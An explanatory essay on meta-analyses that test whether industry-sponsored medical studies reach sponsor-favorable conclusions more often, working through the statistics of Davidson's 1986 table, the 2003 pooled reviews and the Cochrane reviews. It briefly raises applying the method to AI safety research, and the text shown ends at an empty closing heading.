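# Meta-analyses that compare study conclusions by sponsor, and whether AI safety research could support one

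## What these meta-analyses measure

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies into one estimate. Most meta-analyses in medicine combine trials of a treatment to estimate how well it works. A smaller number test whether studies funded by an interested party reach conclusions that favor that party more often than other studies do. In medicine, the interested party is usually the company that makes the drug or device. Companies run or fund many of the trials of their own products, and doctors choose treatments partly based on those trials, so an unfavorable result can cost the company a lot of money.

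In any field where sponsors have a stake in the results, one can ask whether studies' conclusions differ by sponsor. AI safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is such a field, since the companies that build the systems also pay for part of the research on their dangers. Medical researchers have studied the question quantitatively for about forty years, so the method is easiest to learn from their work.

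A single study can't show whether its sponsor influenced its conclusion. If a company pays for a trial of its new drug and the authors conclude that the drug works, the company's money may have produced that conclusion, or the drug may simply work. A close reading might show how the trial could have gone wrong, such as through a convenient dose or a weak comparison drug, but not what the same trial would have found under another sponsor. With many studies, researchers can compare how often trials with and without company funding favor the new treatment. If the company-funded trials favor it much more often, that difference needs an explanation.

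Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, notes that researchers often liken this design to a medical study, with industry funding as the treatment and the state of medical research as the outcome. The analogy describes the arithmetic well but is less useful for inferring causes, because nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random.

### Papers about papers

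A study's sponsor is the organization that pays for all or part of it. Some researchers also count a company that only supplied free drugs, and others don't. A primary study is an original piece of research, such as one drug trial.

In a comparison paper, researchers collect a set of primary studies, record who paid for each one and whether its outcome favors the sponsor's product, and compare how often that happens with and without a sponsor. In a pooled review, other researchers collect comparison papers and combine the ratios from those comparisons into one.

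The best-known pooled reviews come from Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence and a handbook on how to conduct them. A systematic review is a literature review with explicit rules for finding and admitting studies. In an ordinary review, the authors may choose which studies to include, as *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* points out. Cochrane does not allow industry support for its reviews, according to *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, although one of the ten Cochrane reviews in that paper's sample had such support.

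Cochrane's 2012 review of industry sponsorship shows the two levels. It assessed 48 comparison papers. According to *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary for family doctors, it pooled 14 of them on the question of whether a treatment was effective, and those 14 covered 1,588 primary studies. The sample size is therefore 14 or 1,588, depending on the level. Writers in this field often confuse the two. For example, *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a research protocol from surgery, describes the 48 papers as "48 primary studies", although each paper is itself a study of other studies.

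The second level exists because comparison papers reach different conclusions. The surgery protocol lists 11 of them from various surgical fields. Five found a significant association between industry sponsorship and positive outcomes, and six did not. Those six aren't strong evidence against an association, since a paper that covers few trials can easily miss a real difference. Only two of the 11 used a systematic search for trials. Instead of counting papers, a pooled review takes a weighted average of their results, in which more precise results get more weight, according to an archived edition of Cochrane's handbook. But the average depends on every coding decision in the comparison papers, and it can count the same trial twice if two papers include it.

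### One table, worked through

One of the earliest comparison papers, published by R. A. Davidson in 1986, covers 107 controlled clinical trials that appeared in five major general medical journals in 1984. Davidson counted a trial as company-supported if the acknowledgments mentioned company support or an author worked for the company, but not if the company only supplied the drug or placebo for free. Davidson then recorded whether each trial favored a new therapy or a traditional one. Favoring the new therapy works as a proxy for favoring the sponsor's product as long as companies mostly back the new therapy, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

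| | Favored the new therapy | Favored the traditional therapy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-supported trials | 33 | 4 | 37 |
| Other trials | 43 | 27 | 70 |
| All trials | 76 | 31 | 107 |

The "other" row includes trials that named no source of funding, so a few company trials may be hiding in it.

The ratios use only the four inner cells. Among company-supported trials, 33 of 37 (89%) favored the new therapy, compared with 43 of 70 (61%) among the others. The risk ratio is the first share divided by the second, 0.892 / 0.614 = 1.45, so company-supported trials were about one and a half times as likely to favor the new therapy. A risk ratio of 1 would mean no difference. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the event is often a death or a disease, but here it just means a share.

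Odds are the number of favorable trials divided by the number of unfavorable ones, rather than by the total. They are 33/4 = 8.25 for company-supported trials and 43/27 = 1.59 for the others, so the odds ratio is 8.25 / 1.59 = 5.2.

The same table therefore yields a risk ratio of 1.45 and an odds ratio of 5.2, both correct. The two ratios are close when an event is rare and differ more when it is common, because odds and risk themselves do. Training slides from Cochrane (2022) give examples from single groups. If 5 people in 65 have a headache, the risk is 0.077 and the odds are 0.083, but if 130 people in 165 are still awake, the risk is 0.79 and the odds are 3.71. Favorable trials are very common, so the two ratios differ a lot in this field. The usual error is to read an odds ratio as a risk ratio and report that sponsored trials are "five times as likely" to favor the sponsor. Higgins,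 Li and Deeks (2024), in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, warn that this misreading is quite common in published reports and overstates the effect.

The risk ratio has a maximum that depends on the comparison group. When 61% of that group is already favorable, the observed risk ratio cannot exceed 1 / 0.614, or 1.63, even if every sponsored trial favors the sponsor. Davidson's 1.45 is therefore closer to the maximum than it looks. The size of the risk ratio also depends on which outcome counts as the event. In Davidson, 11% of company-supported trials and 39% of the others favored the traditional therapy, so the others were 3.6 times as likely to do so. Switching the event only changes the odds ratio to its reciprocal. As a rule of thumb, Higgins and colleagues suggest counting the less common state as the event, which here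 would be the unfavorable trial. Reviews of sponsorship generally count the favorable one, which partly explains why their risk ratios look so modest.

If the 37 company-supported trials had favored the new therapy at the same 61% rate as the other trials, about 23 would have done so. Instead 33 did, roughly ten more, and the table does not show which trials account for the difference.

### How sure the ratio is

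Davidson would have found somewhat different counts, and a different ratio, in another year's journals. A confidence interval expresses how much the ratio could vary through chance alone. Statisticians compute it on a logarithmic scale because a halving (0.5) and a doubling (2) are equal changes in opposite directions, yet they average to 1.25. Their logarithms average to 0, which is the logarithm of 1, the ratio that means no difference.

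For Davidson's odds ratio the steps are short:

- The natural logarithm of 5.18 is 1.645.
- Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is √(1/33 + 1/4 + 1/43 + 1/27) = 0.584.
- Going 1.96 standard errors to either side gives 0.50 and 2.79.
- Undoing the logarithm gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.65 to 16.3.

A similar calculation for the risk ratio gives an interval of 1.17 to 1.80. Both intervals are above 1, which is consistent with the p-value of 0.002 that Davidson reported.

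The 95% describes the method of computing the interval. According to BCcampus' *Fundamental Statistics*, if researchers repeated the study endlessly and computed an interval each time, 95% of those intervals would contain the true effect, provided the assumptions behind the calculation hold. People often misread this as a 95% chance that the true odds ratio lies between 1.65 and 16.3.

The odds ratio's interval, 1.65 to 16.3, is very wide because one cell contains only four trials. The term 1/4 makes up almost three quarters of the sum under the square root. If two of those four trials moved into the favorable column, the odds ratio would rise from 5.2 to 11, while the risk ratio would rise only from 1.45 to 1.54. Any comparison paper in which nearly all sponsored studies are favorable will have this problem.

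The confidence interval also accounts only for chance. If companies tend to test drugs that were already more likely to succeed, a sample of ten thousand trials would produce a narrow interval around a ratio that still combines sponsors' influence on the results with their choice of drugs.

### From Davidson to Cochrane

The first two pooled reviews appeared in 2003. *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research* (Bekelman, Li and Gross 2003) covered financial ties across biomedical research, pooled eight comparison papers, and reported an odds ratio of 3.60. The second review, in the BMJ, covered only drug companies and reported an odds ratio of 4.05. Cochrane published its own review in 2012 and updated it in 2017. The update, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, covers 75 comparison papers on drugs and devices and reports risk ratios instead, with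 1.34 for favorable conclusions. The effects behind 3.60 and 1.34 are probably similar in size, because if 61% of unsponsored studies are favorable, as in Davidson's table, an odds ratio of 3.60 is equivalent to a risk ratio of 1.39. Only a few reviews pool results like this, but Sismondo counts hundreds of published studies of industry influence since the mid-1990s.

### What the design needs

Three things have to hold before the ratio means much, and Davidson's table is small enough to show why each matters.

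The first is reliable coding. Two people reading the same study should agree on who paid for it and whom its outcome favors. When two trials out of 107 can double an odds ratio, even a little disagreement between coders can change the result a lot. Cochrane had two assessors extract the data, and it counted favorable results (what the data show) separately from favorable conclusions (what the authors say about the data). Identifying who paid is fairly easy in medicine because, as Sismondo observes, most reports of clinical trials declare their funding.

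The sponsored and unsponsored studies also have to be comparable. They must ask the same question in much the same way, so that the sponsor is the main difference between them. Davidson's paper lists several possible reasons for the 1986 finding. One is that companies may select drugs likely to prove effective, which would produce lopsided counts even if no one distorted a result. Another is that researchers may fear losing their funding if they submit an unfavorable study. The counts alone can't show which explanation is right, because both would produce the same ones.

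Sismondo gives this doubt less weight, arguing that because there is no reason for non-industry funding to skew results in any consistent direction, "one can only conclude that industry funding biases the outcomes". That seems too quick, because the premise is about unsponsored trials and doesn't address which drugs end up in sponsored ones. Medicine does have many similar trials, and Sismondo notes that those within one area are often uniform enough for a meta-analysis. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reported in 2013 that less was known about the effects of industry funding on basic science than about its effects on clinical research.

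Finally, there have to be enough studies at both levels. A comparison paper needs enough primary studies in every cell, including the one for sponsored studies that went against the sponsor. A pooled review needs enough comparison papers with ratios it can combine. Of the 75 papers in Cochrane's 2017 review, 29 contributed to the pooled ratio for conclusions and only four to the one for harms.

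## The pooled odds ratios of 2003

For *Scope and impact of financial conflicts of interest in biomedical research*, Bekelman, Li and Gross set out to collect all the quantitative evidence on financial ties between industry, researchers and universities, not only comparisons of outcomes by sponsor. They searched MEDLINE, a large database of medical papers, for papers from January 1980 to October 2002. They also searched the Web of Science citation database and the reference lists of the papers they found, and asked experts for more. They screened 1,664 citations, read 144 articles in full and kept 37, all in English.

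Most of those 37 papers cover other matters, such as how common the ties are (about a quarter of investigators had industry affiliations) or how universities and journals manage them. The eight comparison papers cover 1,140 primary studies, and the pooled odds ratio for "pro-industry conclusions" is 3.60 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 4.91). Randomized trials, which assign treatments by chance, gave a higher ratio (4.14) than the other designs (3.00). One investigator extracted the data from all 37 papers, so nobody independently checked the extracted counts.

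### Pooling by hand

Bekelman, Li and Gross pooled with the Mantel-Haenszel method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1959. It needs only the four inner cells of each paper's table. Call the favorable and unfavorable sponsored studies *a* and *b*, the favorable and unfavorable unsponsored studies *c* and *d*, and the total *n*. In Davidson's table these are 33, 4, 43, 27 and 107. The pooled odds ratio is then

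(sum over all papers of *a* × *d* / *n*) ÷ (sum over all papers of *b* × *c* / *n*)

With a single paper, *n* cancels and the formula becomes the ordinary odds ratio.

Five of the eight papers compare drug-company studies with others, and the BMJ review of the same year lists the counts for all five. The four besides Davidson's cover drug studies from symposiums (Cho and Bero), economic analyses of cancer drugs (Friedberg and colleagues), trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer (Djulbegovic and colleagues), and drug trials in five major medical journals (Yaphe and colleagues).

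| Comparison paper | Sponsored, favorable | Unsponsored, favorable | Odds ratio | *a* × *d* / *n* | *b* × *c* / *n* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 33 of 37 | 43 of 70 | 5.2 | 8.3 | 1.6 |
| Cho and Bero | 39 of 40 | 89 of 112 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| Friedberg | 19 of 20 | 15 of 24 | 11.4 | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Djulbegovic | 26 of 35 | 54 of 101 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| Yaphe | 181 of 209 | 62 of 96 | 3.5 | 20.2 | 5.7 |
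| Sum | 298 of 341 | 263 of 403 | | 47.3 | 11.8 |

The pooled odds ratio for these five is 47.3 / 11.8 = 4.0, and the usual formula for its confidence interval gives about 2.6 to 6.1.

The pooled figure is an average of the five odds ratios weighted by the last column, *b* × *c* / *n*, because multiplying a paper's odds ratio by that number gives its *a* × *d* / *n*. Yaphe and colleagues' paper gets 48% of the weight. The two papers with the highest odds ratios, 10.1 and 11.4, get 8% between them. This low weight is appropriate because each of those ratios depends on a single unfavorable sponsored study. If Cho and Bero had found two such studies instead of one, their odds ratio would have been 4.9. A plain average of the five odds ratios would be 6.5, with much of that coming from those two papers.

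Adding up all the studies and computing one odds ratio from the bottom row gives 3.7 rather than 4.0, because it compares studies across papers. Yaphe and colleagues contributed 61% of the sponsored studies but only 24% of the unsponsored ones, so this calculation mostly compares their sponsored trials with other people's unsponsored ones, from other years and on other diseases. The Mantel-Haenszel method compares sponsored with unsponsored studies within each paper first, then averages the results.

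These five papers cover 744 primary studies. If Bekelman, Li and Gross used the same counts, the other three papers cover about 400 studies and must have a combined odds ratio below 3.60, since including them lowers the average from 4.0 to 3.60. The eight papers include work on nicotine and on occupational cohorts (groups of workers whose health researchers follow over time), so the other three provide a different kind of evidence.

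### What the homogeneity test can detect

Pooling in this way assumes that one true odds ratio underlies all the papers and that their results differ only by chance. Reviewers usually check this with a homogeneity test, which compares the scatter of the papers' odds ratios with the scatter expected from chance alone. A low p-value means the ratios differ too much to share one true value. Bekelman, Li and Gross got a p-value of .75, far too high to suggest such a difference.

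The p-value of 0.75 means that the test did not show disagreement among the eight papers, but it is weak evidence that they agree. Several of the papers are small, so the test would detect only large differences. The five odds ratios in the table run from 2.5 to 11.4, yet a standard version of the test still gives a p-value of about 0.54 for them, because the two highest have confidence intervals too wide to show a difference from the others.

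### The review in the BMJ

The drug-company review covered MEDLINE from 1966 and Embase, a similar database, from 1980, both up to December 2002. It included papers in any language, as well as letters and conference abstracts. The first review's English-only search may have missed some of these. Of the 3,351 titles found, 103 articles were read and 30 were kept.

Database searches found only 13 of the 30 papers. The other 17 came from the authors' personal files, outside experts and reference lists. A paper that compares trials by sponsor may have no keyword for that comparison. It is hard to say how the 17 papers differ from the 13, though people probably remember and file striking papers more often.

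Three of the four authors extracted the data independently and settled disagreements by consensus, which is clearly better than using a single extractor. They pooled all 18 comparisons of outcomes, from 15 papers, for which they could compute an odds ratio. Seven comparisons covered economic analyses (whether a drug is worth its price), and eleven covered clinical trials or meta-analyses of them. The pooled odds ratio was 4.05, with a confidence interval of 2.98 to 5.51 and a homogeneity p-value of 0.17.

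The pooled odds ratio is easy to check because the review lists the counts from each paper. Six of the 18 comparisons have a cell with a count of zero. In one, all 16 company-funded psychiatric trials reported a favorable outcome, so there are no unfavorable ones to divide by. A common fix is to add half a study to each of the four cells in such a comparison. With that fix, and with trials of mixed funding counted as sponsored, the Mantel-Haenszel formula gives 4.05 and an interval of 2.98 to 5.51, as printed in the review. Without the fix, it gives 4.11.

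The arithmetic is correct except for one odds ratio. The review lists 3.45 for Yaphe and colleagues' paper, but the counts give 3.54. Somebody probably swapped two digits, and the error did not affect the pooled ratio.

The pool excluded 15 papers. Some were about publication or the quality of methods, and one on economic analyses reported only medians and percentages. Five did compare the outcomes of trials but gave no usable counts. Four of those five found results that favored the sponsor to some degree. The fifth, on AIDS trials that the US National Institutes of Health monitored, found no significant link between industry's handling of the data and the result. Leaving these five out probably didn't inflate the ratio by much.

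### Counting the same evidence twice

A pooled review assumes that each comparison brings new information, and there are two ways in which the 2003 reviews fall short of that.

The BMJ review disclosed several overlaps among the papers it included. Two of them analyzed the same 44 economic studies, one for conclusions and the other for quality of reporting. Seven of the nine studies in one meta-analysis on oral contraceptives also appeared in another. The review also reported one more duplicate article and warned that there could be more overlap, because some papers didn't fully list the studies they covered.

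None of the overlaps they named affects the pooled odds ratio of 4.05, because in each case at least one of the two papers has no outcome counts in the pool. Other repetition does affect it. Friedberg and colleagues coded their 44 cancer-drug studies in two ways, and both codings went into the pool as separate comparisons, which the formula treats as independent evidence. The same happened with 12 studies of a preventive treatment for a respiratory virus. All four industry-funded studies counted as favorable under both codings, while none of the eight others did under one coding and three did under the other.

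Keeping only one coding from each pair changes the pooled odds ratio slightly, to between 3.8 and 4.0, depending on which codings stay in. Counting both makes the confidence interval a little too narrow, and it could seriously distort the result of a smaller review, where two codings of one sample might make up most of the data.

The economic papers probably also share some studies. One covered cost-effectiveness studies from 1990 to mid-1996, another covered cancer-drug analyses from 1988 to 1998, and a third covered cost-effectiveness studies in general medical journals from 1988 to 1994. A 1993 economic study of a cancer drug could be included in all three. Checking for this overlap would require the full lists of included studies.

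All five of the drug-company papers in Bekelman, Li and Gross's pool are also in the other review's pool, where they carry 59% of the weight. People sometimes cite the two pooled odds ratios, 3.60 and 4.05, side by side as if they were independent, but averages that share most of their data tend to agree whether or not the data are good.

The ten papers that only the BMJ review pooled give a similar odds ratio on their own, 4.2. Most are small and several are letters or abstracts, but they cover different diseases and come from different searches, so their agreement is better evidence of replication than the closeness of 3.60 and 4.05.

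### Why 3.60 does not mean 3.6 times as likely

The odds ratio of 3.6 does not mean that sponsored studies were favorable 3.6 times as often as unsponsored ones. That would require at most 28% (1 / 3.6) of the unsponsored studies to be favorable, and in the five papers above that share ranges from 53% to 79%.

The odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio because it equals the risk ratio for favorable studies multiplied by a second ratio for unfavorable ones. In the five papers taken together, 87.4% of sponsored studies and 65.3% of unsponsored ones were favorable, so the risk ratio is 1.34. The unfavorable shares were 12.6% and 34.7%, so an unsponsored study was 2.75 times as likely to be unfavorable. Multiplying 1.34 by 2.75 gives 3.7, the odds ratio when all the studies are lumped into one table.

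The second ratio is close to 1 when favorable studies are rare and grows as they become more common. Here is what the same odds ratio of 3.60 implies at different starting points:

| Unsponsored studies that are favorable | Sponsored studies that are favorable | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.5% | 3.5 |
| 10% | 29% | 2.9 |
| 25% | 55% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 78% | 1.6 |
| 65% | 87% | 1.3 |
| 80% | 94% | 1.2 |
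| 90% | 97% | 1.1 |

The sponsorship literature mostly lives in the lower half of this table.

The Mantel-Haenszel method also has a version for risk ratios. It sums *a* × (*c* + *d*) / *n* over the papers and divides by the sum of *c* × (*a* + *b*) / *n*. For the five shared papers this gives 137.0 / 101.5 = 1.35. For all 18 comparisons in the BMJ review it gives 1.43, from the same counts that produced the odds ratio of 4.05. Readers told "four times" would form quite a different picture of medical research from those told "43% more often".

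None of this makes the odds ratio wrong or the effect small. If 65% of unsponsored studies and 87% of sponsored ones favor a product, then roughly one in five sponsored studies reached a favorable outcome that it would not have reached at the unsponsored rate. Unfavorable findings are also almost three times as common among unsponsored studies. That second ratio is arguably more useful to a doctor trying to find out which drugs don't work.

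The risk ratio also has the practical advantage of varying less across the five papers. It runs only from 1.2 to 1.5, while the odds ratios vary more than fourfold. Cho and Bero's odds ratio of 10.1 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.23, the lowest of the five. Which field appears to have the biggest problem therefore depends on which ratio is used to rank the papers. Part of the risk ratio's stability is artificial, because the ratio is capped.

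Newer work also has a gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* compares trials funded by industry alone with trials funded by industry and others. Results favored the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials (92%) in the first group and 85 of 106 (80%) in the second. The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.9. The risk ratio is 1.15, and it could not exceed 1.25 because the second group's share is already 80%. Every trial in the comparison had some industry funding, so it measures the difference between full and partial sponsorship and doesn't update the 2003 odds ratios of 3.60 and 4.05.

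### One number over a mixture

The eight papers behind the pooled odds ratio of 3.60 cover drug trials, economic analyses, studies of nicotine and studies of workers' health, so "favorable" must mean something different in each. A drug company wants a trial to find a benefit, while an employer whose workers handle a chemical wants a study to find no extra disease. A tobacco company may want either, depending on whether the study is about harm or, say, nicotine's effect on concentration.

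A study with too few participants to detect a real effect will likely find nothing significant. In a drug trial, that means no significant benefit, which counts against the sponsor, but in a study of workers' health it means no significant harm, which counts in the sponsor's favor. A sponsor who wanted to influence the result would therefore run a large trial in the first case and a small study in the second, and a high pooled odds ratio could come from either.

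The BMJ review excluded other industries but still pools different kinds of favorable outcome. One of its eleven clinical comparisons covers the risk of blood clots in women who took third-generation oral contraceptives. All four industry-funded studies found no higher risk than with older pills, and only one of the nine others agreed. The review pools these results with trials in which the favorable outcome is a cure or a benefit.

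The pooled odds ratio of 4.05 hides a difference between the seven economic comparisons, which give 5.7 on their own, and the eleven clinical ones, which give 3.8. The difference may well be due to chance, since the economic comparisons are small and carry only 15% of the weight, but a real difference would make sense. The analyst of a drug's cost-effectiveness chooses many of the inputs, such as the price of a hospital day or how long the benefit lasts, whereas someone running a trial has to wait and see what happens to the patients. If sponsors influence results through such choices, we would expect their influence to be greater in economic analyses.

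The pooled odds ratio of 3.60 estimates a single true value only if every kind of study has the same true odds ratio. Otherwise it is an average whose weights depend on which fields people happened to have studied by 2002 and how many studies they had collected. Random-effects methods let the true ratio vary between papers, but the result still combines studies of different questions, such as nicotine studies and drug trials.

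The direction of the result is much more certain than its size. All five shared papers point the same way, as do 13 of the 16 papers on clinical trials and meta-analyses that the BMJ review found, and the ten papers with no connection to the first review give about the same ratio as the rest. This agreement doesn't show whether the sponsors caused the association. The BMJ review concluded that there was "some kind of systematic bias" and gave badly chosen comparison drugs and unpublished trials as suspected causes.

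## What the Cochrane reviews pooled and found

Andreas Lundh of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen led both Cochrane reviews. Joel Lexchin and Lisa Bero, two of the four people who wrote the 2003 BMJ review, also worked on both. The team kept the BMJ review's basic design but changed most of the details.

### How the team built the reviews

For the 2012 review, Cochrane's team searched MEDLINE from 1948 and Embase from 1980, both to September 2010, as well as the Web of Science, a register of papers on research methods, reference lists and their own files. Papers in any language qualified if they compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies and gave numerical results. Two assessors picked out the candidates, and the whole team decided which to include. The team also requested unpublished data for the included papers, which may have let them keep some that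 the 2003 reviewers would have dropped for lack of usable counts.

The team kept these outcomes apart:

- whether the results favored the sponsor's product, separately for efficacy (does it work?) and harms
- whether the authors' conclusions favored it
- the effect size, meaning how large a benefit the study found
- the risk of bias in the study's methods
- whether the conclusions agreed with the results

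Suppose a company-funded trial finds that a new painkiller does slightly better than an old one, but the difference is not statistically significant, and the authors recommend the new drug anyway. An assessor would typically code the result as unfavorable, the conclusion as favorable, and the two as disagreeing. In the 2003 pools, the same trial could count as favorable or unfavorable, depending on which outcome the comparison paper had recorded.

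For the 2017 update, the team searched for papers from 2010 to early 2015 and found 27 more, bringing the total to 75. Sismondo, a co-author of the 2012 review, says the 75 papers cover more than 8,000 trials.

### Fixed and random effects

The 2003 reviewers pooled their papers with a fixed-effect model, which treats every paper's ratio as an estimate of the same true ratio. In the simplest version of the model, each paper's weight is 1 / SE², where SE is the standard error of the logarithm of its ratio.

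A random-effects model assumes that the true ratio differs from paper to paper and estimates the average true ratio. Each paper's weight becomes 1 / (SE² + τ²), where τ (tau) is the typical distance, on the logarithmic scale, between one paper's true ratio and the average. Since τ² is the same for every paper, adding it makes the weights more equal.

The five drug-company papers from the 2003 pools show how much this can matter. The last column assumes an invented τ of 0.2 for illustration.

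| Comparison paper | Risk ratio | Weight, fixed effect | Weight if τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 1.45 | 12% | 20% |
| Cho and Bero | 1.23 | 51% | 24% |
| Friedberg | 1.52 | 5% | 15% |
| Djulbegovic | 1.39 | 8% | 18% |
| Yaphe | 1.34 | 23% | 22% |
| Pooled (95% confidence interval) | | 1.31 (1.21 to 1.41) | 1.37 (1.12 to 1.67) |

With random-effects weights, the pooled ratio moves toward the smaller papers' results and the interval becomes more than twice as wide. The wider interval is appropriate if the true ratios differ, because five papers are then a small sample of the possible fields and periods, however many trials each paper contains.

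Besides the p-value of a homogeneity test, reviewers usually report a measure called I². It starts from a sum called Q. For each paper, take the distance between its log ratio and the pooled one, square it, and divide by SE². If only chance were at work, Q would be about equal to the number of papers minus one. I² is the share of Q above that expected value:

I² = (Q − (number of papers − 1)) / Q

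For the five papers, Q is 3.4 and its expected value is 4, so the formula gives a negative number, which reviewers report as 0%. If Q had been 16, I² would be 75%, meaning that three quarters of the scatter is beyond what chance would produce. I² doesn't measure how far apart the ratios are. It can be high for papers with very large samples even when their true ratios differ by a trivial amount, because their chance errors are so small. With only a few papers, I² is very imprecise.

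Adding a paper to a fixed-effect pool always narrows the confidence interval, but in a random-effects pool, a new paper whose result differs from the earlier ones raises τ and can widen the interval.

### The two editions side by side

Each cell gives the risk ratio, its 95% confidence interval and, where the reviewers reported it, the number of comparison papers behind it.

| Outcome | 2012 review | 2017 update |
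|---|---|---|
| Favorable efficacy results | 1.24 (1.14 to 1.35), 14 papers | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37), 25 papers |
| Favorable harms results | 1.87 (1.54 to 2.27), 3 papers | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93), 4 papers |
| Favorable conclusions | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.44), 21 papers | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51), 29 papers |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.32 (1.05 to 1.65) | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50), 13 papers |
| Conclusions agree with results | 0.84 (0.70 to 1.01), 5 papers | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98), 6 papers |

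Some sources, including *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, give the 2012 Cochrane review's efficacy ratio as 1.32 (1.21 to 1.44), but the review's abstract and the summary for family doctors both give 1.24.

The stability of the ratios for efficacy and conclusions is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 2017 update builds on the 2012 data. The results of the new papers alone are more informative. If every paper has equal weight and the old papers stayed in the pool unchanged, the new papers would need an average ratio of roughly 1.3 for efficacy and 1.4 for conclusions to move the pooled ratios as they did. The newer papers therefore show no sign that the association was fading. This doesn't settle whether public registration of trials, which became more common in the 2000s, has helped, because a paper from 2013 can cover trials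 from the 1990s.

The confidence interval for conclusions widened even though the number of papers rose from 21 to 29, which suggests that the papers' results vary and that the pooling method accounts for this variation.

### Why the harms estimate lost its precision

The two editions differ most on harms. In 2012, three papers covering 561 studies showed a clear association between industry sponsorship and favorable harms results. In a press release, which Medical Xpress ran as *Industry sponsorship leads to bias in reported findings of clinical trials* (2012), the publisher told journalists that industry-sponsored studies found fewer harmful side effects. The later edition added a fourth paper, and its interval runs from 0.64 to 2.93. That is consistent with sponsored studies being about a third less likely to report favorable harms results or almost three times as likely.

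The confidence intervals imply that the standard error of the log ratio was 0.10 in 2012 and 0.39 in 2017. Adding a paper to a fixed-effect pool can't make the estimate less precise, so in 2017 the reviewers either used a random-effects model on papers whose results differed widely, or replaced or recoded some of the earlier data.

A single disagreeing paper would be enough to lower the average from 1.87 to 1.37. Suppose the three papers of 2012 were equally large and each had a ratio of 1.87. A fourth paper of the same size would need a ratio of about 0.54 to bring the random-effects average down that far, meaning that its sponsored studies reported favorable harms results about half as often as the others. The standard random-effects calculation would then give an interval of 0.74 to 2.52, close to the actual one. This is a reconstruction, and real papers differ in size, but it shows how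 easily one paper could change the 2012 estimate. The earlier interval of 1.54 to 2.27 looked precise only because the three papers happened to agree.

Cochrane summarized the 2017 estimate as "similar harms results", which is too strong because the wide confidence interval includes both no difference and the 2012 estimate of 1.87.

### Quality ratings, and the effect sizes nobody could pool

Cochrane rates the evidence behind a pooled estimate as high, moderate, low or very low, by how confident reviewers are that the true value is close to the estimate. Reviewers normally lower the rating for weak study methods, disagreement between studies, wide confidence intervals, or signs that some results went unpublished. In 2017 the team rated the evidence as moderate for efficacy results, low for conclusions and very low for harms.

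The preceding paragraphs explain the very low rating for harms. Conclusions received a lower rating than efficacy, even though the two ratios are similar. Checking whether a result is statistically significant usually means reading a number, while deciding whether a conclusion favors a drug takes judgment. The interval for conclusions is also wider, which counts against them. The moderate rating for efficacy looks generous, because the usual rules start any comparison without random assignment at low.

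Nineteen papers compared effect sizes by sponsor, but the team pooled none of them because the papers reported their data in different ways and their results varied. A risk ratio needs only four counts per paper, but pooling effect sizes requires every paper to use a common scale and report how uncertain its figure is. One paper might give the average benefit in standard deviations, another a median percentage improvement, and a third only that the difference was not significant. The 2012 review included ten papers that compared effect sizes, of which five found larger effects in sponsored studies and five found no difference.

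This is a serious gap, because coding a trial as favorable or not discards most of its information and makes the outcome depend on the trial's size. Say a drug helps 60% of patients and its comparator 50%. A trial with 100 patients in each group has about a 30% chance of a statistically significant result, and one with 500 in each group has about an 89% chance. If companies ran all the large trials and universities all the small ones, the risk ratio for favorable results would be about 3, even though the drug's effect was the same in every trial. Comparing effect sizes would show no difference between sponsors. The five-to-five split of 2012 is therefore a reason to doubt that the pooled efficacy ratio reflects generally larger reported benefits.

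### What the risk-of-bias items miss

Medical reviewers judge a trial's methods with a standard set of questions:

- Was the order in which patients got one treatment or the other truly random? (sequence generation)
- Could the person enrolling patients foresee who would get which treatment? (allocation concealment)
- Did patients and doctors know who was getting what? (blinding)
- How many patients dropped out? (follow-up)
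- Did the authors report all the outcomes they had planned to measure? (selective outcome reporting)

In 2017 the team found no difference between sponsored and other studies on four of these questions, and on blinding the sponsored studies did better. *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes* reports that, of the nine papers that had assessed risk of bias by 2012, four found no difference and five found less risk in industry studies. These results suggest that sloppy trials don't explain why sponsors get favorable results. They aren't very surprising, since companies have the money to make an identical-looking placebo and must convince regulators.

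The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias "that cannot be explained by standard 'Risk of bias' assessments". It is well supported that these assessments can't explain the difference in results by sponsor, but that doesn't necessarily make the difference a bias. The assessments check whether a trial answers its question properly, and they aren't designed to detect a question that favors one answer. For example, a trial that tests a new drug against too low a dose of the old one can get a perfect score. Sismondo lists other such choices, including which patients to enroll, how long to run the trial and which stand-in measure to use for the outcome that matters.

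Disagreement between a study's results and its conclusions is a more direct sign that something goes wrong in sponsored studies. Sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often as those of other studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a review of research on artificially sweetened drinks, describes the typical worry as an unfavorable result followed by a favorable conclusion. A company's choice of a promising drug doesn't easily explain the lower agreement, because each study's conclusions are compared with its own results.

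Still, the evidence for this mismatch is limited, because only six papers contributed and the upper end of the interval is 0.98. In the 2012 review, the ratio was 0.84 and the upper end was 1.01, so adding one paper made the finding significant while barely changing the estimate. The mismatch also can't account for much of the overall association. If favorable wording were the main problem, the ratio for conclusions should be far above the ratio for results, but it is 1.34, only slightly above 1.27.

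### Does sponsorship "lead to" favorable conclusions?

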